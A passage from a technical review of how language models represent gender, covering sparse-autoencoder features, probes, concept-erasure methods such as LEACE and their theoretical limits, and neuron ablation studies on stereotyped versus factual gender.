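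Mean polarity fell from 0.41 in layer 2 to 0.23 in layer 8, where a typical feature's secondary concept was about three quarters as strong as its primary one. Mahran and Simbeck conclude that features become more polysemantic with depth. But only nine features passed the filter in layer 2, compared with 142 in layer 8. One of the nine responded to "male" and had no secondary concept. Without it, the layer 2 average would be about 0.33, the same as in layer 3.

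That still leaves a fall from 0.33 to 0.23, but the filter may account for some of it. Between layers 2 and 8, the autoencoders' squared error grew about eightfold, while the direction of their reconstructions stayed almost as accurate. This suggests that activations are larger in the later layers. If so, more weak and unselective features would pass a fixed threshold of 5 there.

Mahran and Simbeck also mapped which concepts shared features. In layer 1, "female" was at the centre, with family and marriage around it, although only four features had passed the filter. By layer 4, "female", "male", "family" and "marriage" formed a clear cluster with a few links to wealth, scandal and society. By layer 8, almost all the concepts were connected, and marriage had become the main link to society and wealth. The cluster of gender, family and marriage was present in every layer. Love and marriage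 were only weakly linked. Mahran and Simbeck think this fits novels in which people often marry for money and position.

Such a cluster would be expected if concepts that occur together in the training text have overlapping directions, but the prompts would produce some of it anyway. A feature that responded only to the word "wife" would score for both "female" and "marriage", because prompts about wives carry both labels, and its polarity would be low even though it had a single meaning. Prompts that vary gender and marriage independently, such as "the wife", "the husband", "the sister" and "the brother", would be more informative. A marriage feature should fire on the first two, and a female feature on "the wife" and "the sister".

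### Whether "male" is more discrete than "female"

Mahran and Simbeck argue that the model encodes "male" more discretely, while "female" connects to nearly every other concept. They speculate that this is because women narrate the novels and men are often the ones described.

The counts barely support this. Ten of the 121 "female" features (8.3%) had no secondary concept, as did six of the 74 "male" ones (8.1%). "Female" may also look like a hub because 111 of its features have a secondary concept, compared with only 68 for "male", so it would probably be linked to more concepts even if the two were equally mixed.

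The strongest features are better evidence for the claim. Six of the seven that Mahran and Simbeck list have "male" as their primary concept, including one in layer 6 with an AP of 0.74 and no secondary concept. Mean polarity is also slightly higher for "male", at 0.30 against 0.27. So a few "male" features are unusually clean, but the typical one is hardly cleaner than its "female" counterpart. Those few could easily be an accident, since the results come from a single model and features often fail to recur when an autoencoder is retrained.

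### Clothing colour in images

Gender signals inside a model can also respond to things unrelated to a person's gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied models that take both images and text. These models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which passes through the same layers as the words.

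They compared each patch's vector with the vectors for 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male ones, such as "father". A patch's score is the number of female words among its 20 nearest neighbours minus the number of male words, divided by 20. If 14 are female and six are male, the score is 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Ten images with no people in them scored close to zero.

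The main test used computer-generated pictures of workers whose gender was hidden because they were faceless or covered by their gear. In some pictures, Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of one piece of clothing. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL, the gender signal always leaned male for construction workers, but a pink hat cut it roughly in half. The signal leaned female for nurses and was more than twice as strong for pink scrubs as for blue ones.

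The model may treat pink clothing as evidence that the wearer is a woman. Or it may represent only the colour, with a direction for pink that happens to lie close to those for "girl" and "feminine". The score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures closeness to a list of gendered words that doesn't include "pink". In either case, an edit along this direction could change what the model represents about clothes as well as about people.

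There is a similar result for race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for the sparse features in two Gemma 2 models that best predicted from discharge notes whether a hospital patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In the smaller model, the top feature fired on "African American". It also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on stigmatising associations, namely cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

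### Writing style and the gender of a name

The results so far suggest that models don't separate gender from whatever usually accompanies it. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, reached a different conclusion about two signals of a user's gender, writing style and name. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), adjectives like "lovely", and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct and used "I". They then added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, so that both styles occurred with both kinds of name.

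Van Koevering and Field trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict properties of the text from the model's activations. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the best probe for style was right 98.8% of the time. The best probe for the gender of the name was right 71.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Both were most accurate at layer 5. The style probe did almost as well on prompts with only women's names (97.8%) or only men's (97.6%). Van Koevering and Field infer that the two signals lie in "largely orthogonal subspaces", meaning sets of directions nearly at right angles to each other.

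If that is right, the model can register a style associated with women without registering a woman. But the probes are weak evidence of this, and Van Koevering and Field do not report the angle between the two directions. Two properties can both be easy to read even when their directions overlap, because a detector can correct for the overlap, as in the earlier example with care work. They paired each style with both kinds of name, so their probes could learn such a correction. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the gender of names and then check whether it responds to style in prompts without names.

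The lower accuracy for names may also come partly from the method. The probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a name because a name takes up only a token or two, while style shows up throughout.

The difference from the novels is less surprising given that Van Koevering and Field assigned the names at random, whereas the novelists themselves put women and marriage together.

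Style also had more influence on the answers. Prompts in the style associated with women tended to get plainer and less formal replies, while the gender of the name made almost no difference. The results on replies come from GPT-4 unless the paper states otherwise, and the probes come from Llama, so together they don't show that a model ignores names because it encodes them weakly. Style may be separate from names, but Van Koevering and Field concluded that it is entangled with features the model needs for coherent writing. When they steered Llama along the style direction, the output stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths.

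### Unreliable labels

Mahran and Simbeck checked every feature against prompts they had labelled themselves. Most researchers instead rely on a language model to describe the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and these descriptions are often wrong or too narrow.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, which has public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Some labels were accurate. A feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. But a feature in a later layer, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and so to "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential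 experiences, also responded to the exposure setting of a camera. One with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

The label on a gender feature could be wrong in the same ways. A feature labeled "mothers" might respond to the letters "mother" and also fire on "motherboard", and one labeled "references to women" might be active on nearly everything.

Similar labels don't guarantee similar behavior either. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in a single layer and chose ten terms to fit each feature's description. The matching feature was the one that responded most for only two of the five sets of terms. Someone who searches a dictionary for "female" and finds five entries would have the same trouble choosing between them. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so their work shows that these errors exist but not how common they are.

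Labels can also mislead when applied to a different kind of text. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that fired on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. It seems to respond to replacing parts in general, and the person or model that wrote the label had seen only examples about cars and computers. The problem predates sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), one neuron appeared to encode song titles, based on the sentences that activated it most. In a different dataset, the sentences that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles.

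Even an accurately labelled gender feature may have little to do with gender bias in the model's output. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse features, lists a GPT-2 Small feature labelled "words related to gender issues". The tokens it makes more likely include "gender" and "equality", along with the fragments "puter" and "bent". The feature seems to represent gender as a topic of discussion, so switching it off might have little effect on whether the model writes "she" after "nurse".

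Top examples are an especially poor guide to polysemantic features, because a second meaning may appear only at lower activations, as it did in the care-work example. Reading examples from the whole activation range would help, but may not be enough if a concept is spread over many features. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), such features make sense only as a group, and looking at one alone can suggest a meaning that isn't there. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations."

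### How the choice of texts shapes the result

A study can find only the overlaps its texts allow. Mahran and Simbeck had no label for religion, so a feature that combined women and religion would have counted as "female" with some other secondary concept, or with none. They point out that other categories might have changed the results.

Some researchers select features that appear to respond to a single gender category. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that scores neurons by how much more active they are on one gender category than on all the others, and keeps only those with a clear difference. This addresses overlap between gender categories, but a neuron that fires only on texts about women could still be responding to other content in those texts, such as nursing.

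How a text signals gender also matters. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read 13 user attributes, including gender, from the activations of three models. They trained one set on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user, following the approach of Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) in *Reading Between the Prompts*. These probes scored between 0.98 and 0.99 (1 is perfect) on new prompts of the same kind, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations, where the aim was to recover what the model had inferred about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70 on that task. These scores are averages over all 13 attributes, so the gap for gender alone may be larger or smaller. They still suggest that a gender direction found with sentences like "I am a woman" may miss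 much of what the model infers from ordinary conversation.

### Activity and use

A feature can be active without affecting the output. Van Koevering and Field could read the gender of a name from the activations, but changing the name hardly changed the replies. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that pictures of hairdressers produced a female-leaning signal in the middle layers, but when asked to guess the person's gender, four models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the images. The female signal had faded by the last layer, so a prediction based only on the middle layers would have been wrong.

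Researchers can learn something about a unit's effect without editing it by calculating which words its output makes more likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) lists single neurons that have words such as "herself", "woman" and "actress" at one end of this ranking and "himself" and "male" at the other. Words like "nurse" and "guard" activate these neurons to different degrees, which would link an occupation to a pronoun. But the calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output.

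A strong correlation between a model's activations and its behavior does not show what the activations represent. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how much a cue about the user changed a model's activations and how much it changed the answers. The correlation was as high as 0.87, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model represented the user's group or only continued the text based on the meaning of the words in the cue.

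To test whether their signal affected the model's guesses, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL and asked the model to guess again. The share of nurses it called female dropped from 65% to 30%, while the share of firefighters stayed at zero.

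## What theory says about removing one concept from a shared representation

Removing a gender direction changed Qwen2-VL's guesses about nurses, but an edit like this can also change whatever overlaps with gender. Such edits, known as concept erasure, transform a representation so that no classifier or later layer that takes it as input can predict a chosen attribute from it. In some cases the edit has been proved to destroy other information too, while in others the known methods destroy it but a better method might not.

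### Gender in word embeddings

Concept erasure began with word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from the texts it appears in. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) derived a gender direction from word pairs such as "she" and "he". They projected this direction out of words that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in words whose meaning includes gender, such as "sister".

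*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the edited words still formed gendered clusters. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to other words that people associate with women, such as "receptionist". A clustering program could therefore recover much of the old division without being given the gender direction, because the associations between words extended over many directions and the projection had removed only one.

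### Projecting out an overlapping direction

A projection can also remove too much. In the earlier example, the activation was $h = a\,g + b\,c$, where $g$ stands for gender, $c$ for care work, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. Take a woman ($a = +1$) and a man ($a = -1$) whose texts contain the same amount of care work, $b = 2$. The reading along $c$ is

$$c \cdot h = b + 0.3\,a$$

which gives 2.3 for the woman and 1.7 for the man. A later layer that reads care work along $c$ would find more of it in her text than in his. Projecting out $g$ subtracts $(a + 0.3\,b)\,g$ from the activation and leaves

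$$c \cdot h' = (1 - 0.3^2)\,b = 0.91\,b.$$

| Edit | Woman's reading along $c$ | Man's reading along $c$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Projecting out $g$ | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Zeroing a one-sided "female" feature | 1.82 | 1.7 | 0.12 |

The projection closes the gap but removes 9% of the care signal. The loss is the square of the cosine, so it would be 36% at a cosine of 0.6.

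Zeroing a "female" sparse feature has a different effect because the feature covers only half of the gender axis. The woman's reading along $g$ is 1.6, so the edit subtracts the active feature. The feature is inactive for the man, whose reading is −0.4, so his representation doesn't change. A small gap in care work remains, and a reader can still tell the two apart because she is now at 0 along $g$ and he is at −0.4. The edit would also change the representations of men with enough care work to activate the feature.

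### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out how to change a vector as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting a given attribute in it. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and bases its answer on the total.

Least-squares concept erasure guarantees that, on the data used to fit the edit, no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than one that always gives the same answer. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is true exactly when every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are enough because, with the usual (convex) ways of scoring errors, a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real vectors as it would if each were replaced by its group's average. When the averages are equal, those replacements are identical, so the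 classifier gives the same answer for every one.

The edit itself is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the representations. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. $P$ then picks out the part of the whitened data that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two genders, $P$ covers a single direction.

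The guarantee requires only that the edit send the difference between the group averages to zero. Among the edits that do this, LEACE is the one that keeps the average squared distance between old and new vectors as small as possible, so it makes a smaller change than an ordinary projection. If care work varies independently of gender in the example, LEACE subtracts only $a\,g$, and the reading along $c$ is exactly 2 for both people. The ordinary projection also subtracted $0.3\,b\,g$, which had nothing to do with gender, and so lost 9% of the care signal.

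Belrose and colleagues tested the method on *Bias in Bios*, with embeddings from BERT, an early language model. Editing the embeddings lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and cut the typical gap between women and men in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. A similar result is likely whenever someone trains a new classifier on edited embeddings.

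Later layers can reintroduce erased information, so Belrose and colleagues also fitted LEACE to each layer in turn, using activations already changed by the earlier edits. When they erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage came from losing a concept the model needs. They proposed testing narrower concepts next, and gender is much narrower than part of speech.

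### Nonlinear readers

A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose that along some axis half of the women are at +1, the other half at −1, and all the men at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing about gender from this axis, but squaring the value gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use gender after LEACE is applied.

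Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can make an attribute undetectable to every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could store the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Because the conjecture concerns the worst case, it doesn't rule out good results on ordinary embeddings.

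### When gender predicts profession

The refitted classifier could recover much of its bias because LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men only over the whole dataset, while the gap in true positive rates compares women and men within one profession.

Equalising the group averages can widen the gap between a woman and a man with the same level of care work, $b$. In the care-work example, suppose this time that the women in the data have an average $b$ of 3 and the men an average of 1, with the same spread around each. To equalise the averages, LEACE has to remove the difference in care work along with the difference in gender. The new reading along $c$ is $b - a$, which averages 2 for both groups. But a woman with $b = 2$ now has a reading of 1, while a man with $b = 2$ has a reading of 3. Her reading was 0.6 above his before the edit and is 2 below it afterwards.

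He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Let $q$ be the share of nurses in a dataset, $\rho_1$ the share of women among the nurses, and $\rho_0$ the share of women among everyone else. After an edit that gives women and men the same overall average,

$$(1-q)\,k_0 + q\,k_1 = -\,q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

Here $k_1$ is the covariance between the representation and gender among nurses, $k_0$ is the same covariance among everyone else, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average representations of the two groups. If women are more common among nurses and the representation still separates nurses from others on average, the right-hand side is not zero. Then $k_0$ and $k_1$ can't both be zero, so a linear reader can still find gender within at least one of the groups. Both can be zero only if the representation loses the average difference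 between nurses and other people.

He et al. show that SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance with profession, must also leave gender readable within professions, for the same reason. They also prove a version of this result for nonlinear classifiers. If an edited representation is fully independent of gender but still informative about profession, gender and the representation must be related within at least one profession.

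He and colleagues ran their experiments on images, though the theorem applies to any vectors. One dataset consisted of chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung and for a chest tube, a common treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker trying to detect the tube from the embeddings did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis, so the edit would have passed a routine check. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A check on gender could fail in the same way if it were run only on the dataset as a whole.

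Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences between groups within each class and lets the overall averages differ. In the care-work example, with levels of care work as the classes, a woman and a man with the same $b$ would have the same representation. The women's average would stay higher because the women in the data do more care work. A reader could still guess gender from care work, but anyone who knows how much care work a person does can make that guess without the representation. Fitting the edit requires labels for both gender and profession, and the guarantee again covers only linear readers.

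The choice between the two edits depends on their purpose. Equality within a profession seems the better target for a hiring tool that should treat equally qualified women and men alike. An edit meant to prevent anyone from inferring a person's gender needs equality over the whole dataset, even though this also removes other information.

### A limit for every kind of reader

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses the strictest case, in which no reader of any kind can learn anything about the attribute. It measures information in bits. Let $A$ be gender, $X$ the original representation and $Z$ the edited one. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and the mutual information $I(Z;X)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ provides about $X$. If $Z$ provides none about gender, then

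$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The right-hand side, $H(X \mid A)$, is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once gender is known. Since $H(X) = H(X \mid A) + I(X;A)$, perfect erasure loses at least $I(X;A)$ bits, the amount of information the representation held about gender.

The paper gives a small example with four equally likely representations, two for each of two groups. They carry two bits, one of which is the group. An edit that merges each representation from one group with one from the other keeps the remaining bit and so reaches the bound.

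The set-up assumes a finite number of possible representations, none of which occurs in both groups, and an edit that works without being given the group label. A biography with no clue to the person's gender could break the assumption that the groups share no representations. Perfect erasure can reach the bound of $H(X \mid A)$ bits if the representations in both groups have the same set of probabilities, in any order. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible but keeps less information. A partial edit can keep more than $H(X \mid A)$ bits, but each additional bit leaks at least one bit about the group.

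The bound counts the bits lost, regardless of what they are about, so even a loss of one bit or less can be important. Suppose a representation records only gender and profession. Three quarters of the women are nurses and one quarter are engineers, and the proportions are reversed for men. An edit could merge female nurses with male engineers, and female engineers with male nurses. The first merged group would contain three quarters of each gender, so knowing someone's group would give no information about their gender, and the edit would reach the bound exactly. If there are as many women as men, half the people in each merged group are nurses, so all the information about profession is lost as well.

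In this example, perfect erasure of gender also limits how accurately any classifier can predict profession. The classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is $t$, it is wrong about at least $|0.75 - t|$ of the women and $|0.25 - t|$ of the men. These error rates add up to at least 0.5, so at least a quarter of all its answers are wrong. No method can avoid this limit, because it results from the different mix of professions among the women and men in the data. If both genders had the same mix, the limit would disappear.

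### Nonlinear erasure on Bias in Bios

Current methods may fall well short of these limits, in which case they remove more of the other information than they have to. Several recent methods try to stop nonlinear classifiers from detecting gender by matching more than the average representations of women and men. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a learned projection that makes the whole distribution of women's representations resemble the men's. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes gender more thoroughly but also removes more of the other information.

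Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove gender gradually with a series of small networks. Each network is trained to reduce a measure of nonlinear dependence on gender while preserving other information. The supervised version also uses the profession labels in training. Before the edit, a classifier could predict gender from BERT's embeddings of the biographies with 99.4% accuracy. Obliviator brought this close to 53.7%, the accuracy of always answering "man" in this dataset, and cut the typical gap in true positive rates from 0.157 to 0.046.

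In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham reported a better trade-off with a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder edits the embedding, and a decoder must rebuild the original from the edited version and the gender label. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse, and a penalty on any remaining dependence on gender pushes it to do so. The method uses no profession labels.

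The comparison below comes from Simai and colleagues, who ran both methods on the same embeddings. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Source of embeddings | Gender accuracy after the edit | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
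| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

On BERT, the new method kept 13 to 18 percentage points more accuracy than Obliviator at about the same level of gender leakage. That much of Obliviator's accuracy loss therefore came from its method rather than from a fundamental limit. The LLaMA result looks best, but the edit left more gender information there than in the other models, with leakage at 63%.

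The measured amount of gender information also depends on the classifier used to detect it. In one test by Akbari and colleagues, a neural network predicted gender from edited embeddings no better than chance, while another type of classifier was still about 80% accurate. They now report the best of ten attempts with two types of classifier. A result close to chance means that the classifiers tried so far have failed, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone.

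In the ideal case, where the decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly and the edited version is fully independent of gender, the new method provably keeps $H(X \mid A)$ bits, the most that the bound allows. But the proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of gender, and profession is not. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the two are entangled, no edit can erase one and fully preserve the other.

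A simulation of erasure used artificial data with three hidden quantities, one of which was tied more and more closely to the erased attribute. The attribute stayed unreadable throughout. The two independent quantities survived almost intact, while the third gradually faded as its link to the attribute grew. If biographies behave the same way, removing gender should leave information such as a person's home town alone but weaken information such as whether the person is a nurse.

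Akbari and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tweets labelled for sentiment and for race, which was inferred from dialect. With balanced data, reducing the accuracy of predicting race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point, from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, the same amount of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. They think a skewed sample gives a misleading estimate of how race and sentiment are related. Whether or not they are right, researchers who fit an edit on balanced data should lose less accuracy.

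They also found that erasure reduces accuracy less in larger models. With DeepSeek embeddings, accuracy on profession labels fell only mildly even at full erasure. They take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. That seems right for much of the loss, but the data set a minimum loss that no model can avoid. If women and men in a dataset have different mixes of professions, perfect erasure must cause some errors about profession.

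All these experiments edit stored embeddings and then train a new classifier on the result. Editing activations inside a running language model is harder, because its later layers were trained on unedited activations.

### Keeping factual gender

One reply to these limits is that debiasing only needs to remove stereotypical gender, not factual gender. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, which uses a version of LEACE to change the feed-forward weights in the model's upper layers.

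To find the stereotype signal, they ran the model on sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions that people associate with one gender. To find the factual gender signal, they used the same sentences with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They proved that LEACE can remove the stereotype without affecting the correlation with factual gender if the two signals are at right angles and are independent of each other once the representation is known. They consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model, so their practical method lacks this guarantee. It compares how strongly each dimension correlates with the two signals and tries to preserve those that mainly carry factual gender.

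They then measured how much the model's preference for "he" over "she" depended on a word's stereotype and how much on its factual gender. On Llama 3 8B, the effect of stereotypes fell from 0.262 to 0.140, but the effect of factual gender also fell, from 0.333 to 0.209. The next table compares how much of each effect remained after this edit and after one that used LEACE without protecting factual gender.

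| Model | Stereotype left, unprotected | Factual left, unprotected | Stereotype left, dual | Factual left, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

The protection preserved more factual gender in all three models, but it also preserved more of the stereotype. On Llama 2 7B, both rose by about five percentage points, which a weaker edit might also have caused. On Llama 3 8B, the stereotype recovered more than factual gender did. The protection had a clear advantage on this measure only in the 13B model.

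The method looks better on WinoBias, a test of whether a model links a pronoun to the right person in a sentence. On Llama 3 8B, both edits cut the accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it from 36.8 points to just under 19. The protected version kept more factual gender information than the other edit, but its scores on two sets of science questions fell by two to four points.

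Dual debiasing can work to the extent that the edited layer stores stereotyped and factual gender in different directions. The upper layers may not keep them separate, because "nurse" and "sister" both raise the probability of the same word, "she". If the model has merged the two into one signal for the next pronoun, no projection at that point can remove one and keep the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem in word embeddings by editing the vector for "nurse" and leaving the one for "sister" alone. In a language model, the vector at the end of a sentence mixes information from all the words before it, so an edit at that position cannot change one word's vector and leave another's alone.

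No theorem rules out removing the stereotype while keeping factual gender. The proven limits apply when the attribute being removed is statistically related to something worth keeping. A word can have factual gender without a stereotype about work, and a profession can have a stereotype without factual gender, so the two are separable in the data. The overlap that Limisiewicz and colleagues found is a practical limit that depends on the model, the layer and the method used to find the two signals.

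## Switching off neurons: stereotypes and factual gender fall together

If one set of neurons linked "nurse" to "she" and another linked "sister" to "she", a researcher could switch off the first set to remove the stereotype and leave the factual link alone. Several studies report that switching off a few neurons reduces bias and does little harm, but most of them did not check whether the model still linked words like "sister" to "she". Veloso and Schütze did check, and found that the edit weakened both stereotypes and factual gender.

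*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) gave some grounds for optimism. The researchers studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries its memory in a set of hidden units, 1,300 in this case. They searched for the smallest group of units they could change to switch the model between "he" and "she" in sentences that gave a person's profession but not their gender. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. Changing about six units at a single word flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases, and the researchers concluded that such units "do not play any other discernible role". But every gender sentence was about someone's profession, so the test could not show whether the same units also supplied "she" after "sister".

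### The GKnow prompts

*GKnow* tests both stereotyped and factual gender. Each prompt contains a clue to someone's gender, and the model has to supply a gendered word. The clue can be a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a first name, a noun such as "sister", or a stereotyped job or trait. The answer comes from a different one of these five categories, which gives 20 combinations. Eight have a stereotype as the clue or the answer, and the other 12 are factual.

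| Answer to predict | Factual prompt | Stereotypical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] |
| Gender | The sister identifies as [female] | The nurse identifies as [female] |
| Name | The sister's name is [Mary] | The nurse's name is [Mary] |
| Gendered noun | Mary is a [mother] | The nurse is a [mother] |
| Stereotyped job or trait | none | The sister is a [nurse] |

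Veloso and Schütze ran their experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-7B, using a sample of 6,992 prompts. They concentrated on the first two rows of the table. In the other rows many answers are possible, and both models gave the expected one a probability below 0.3%.

### Overlapping circuits

They first looked for circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that can do a task more or less alone. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another.

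To find the edges that matter, they paired each prompt with a version in which the person has the opposite gender. The method, called EAP-IG, estimates how much the model's output would change if an edge carried the value from the second version instead of the first. The score for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5}$$

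where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of $u$ on the original and the altered prompt. Each $g$ is a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change at $v$ would affect the model's output. The method takes the five gradients at equal steps as it moves the word vectors from the altered prompt to the original one.

Veloso and Schütze then kept the highest-scoring edges, disabled the rest, and looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of the edges in these models.

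They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 10,000 edges each, with 6,000 in common, have an overlap of 6,000/14,000, or about 0.43. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's performance on one task that remains when only the circuit for another task is running. It is more informative than overlap because circuits can share many edges and still differ in the few that matter.

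In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype had a faithfulness of 1.0 on predicting gender from a pronoun. The connections that lead from "nurse" to "female" were therefore enough to get from "she" to "female" with no loss in performance. Circuits for factual nouns also worked well on stereotypical prompts. On average, circuits for predicting gender preserved 77.2% of performance on gender-prediction prompts and 72.9% on pronoun prompts.

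Part of this agreement may come from the method. Veloso and Schütze altered a stereotypical prompt by replacing the nurse with an explicitly male word, so the two versions differ in factual gender as well as in the stereotype. The method would therefore tend to pick out edges that carry either. Comparing "nurse" with "pilot" would avoid this. Circuits for the same type of answer also share whatever the model needs to produce that answer, such as recognizing that the answer should be a gender.

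### Zeroing the neurons

The ablation experiment is a more direct test. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the expected answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the expected answer. The method raises the activation from zero to $\bar{w}$ in $m = 20$ steps and adds up the effect on $P$ to score the neuron. They computed the scores on prompts that predict gender from a stereotype, because someone trying to remove bias would use such prompts. They then set the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the model on new prompts.

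These are the results for Llama with 50 neurons zeroed. The neutral answer is "they" for pronoun prompts and "person" for gender prompts.

| Prompts | Expected answer | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

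The edit lowered the probability of the expected answer more on stereotypical prompts (21 points) than on factual ones (12 points), but it also made Llama get some factual prompts wrong. On stereotypical prompts, all of the lost probability went to the neutral answer, which also took five points from the opposite gender. This is reasonable, because "they" is a good pronoun for a nurse of unknown gender. On factual prompts, nearly half of the lost probability went to the wrong gender. Before the edit, Llama preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt. Afterwards it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and the neutral answer on another 5%.

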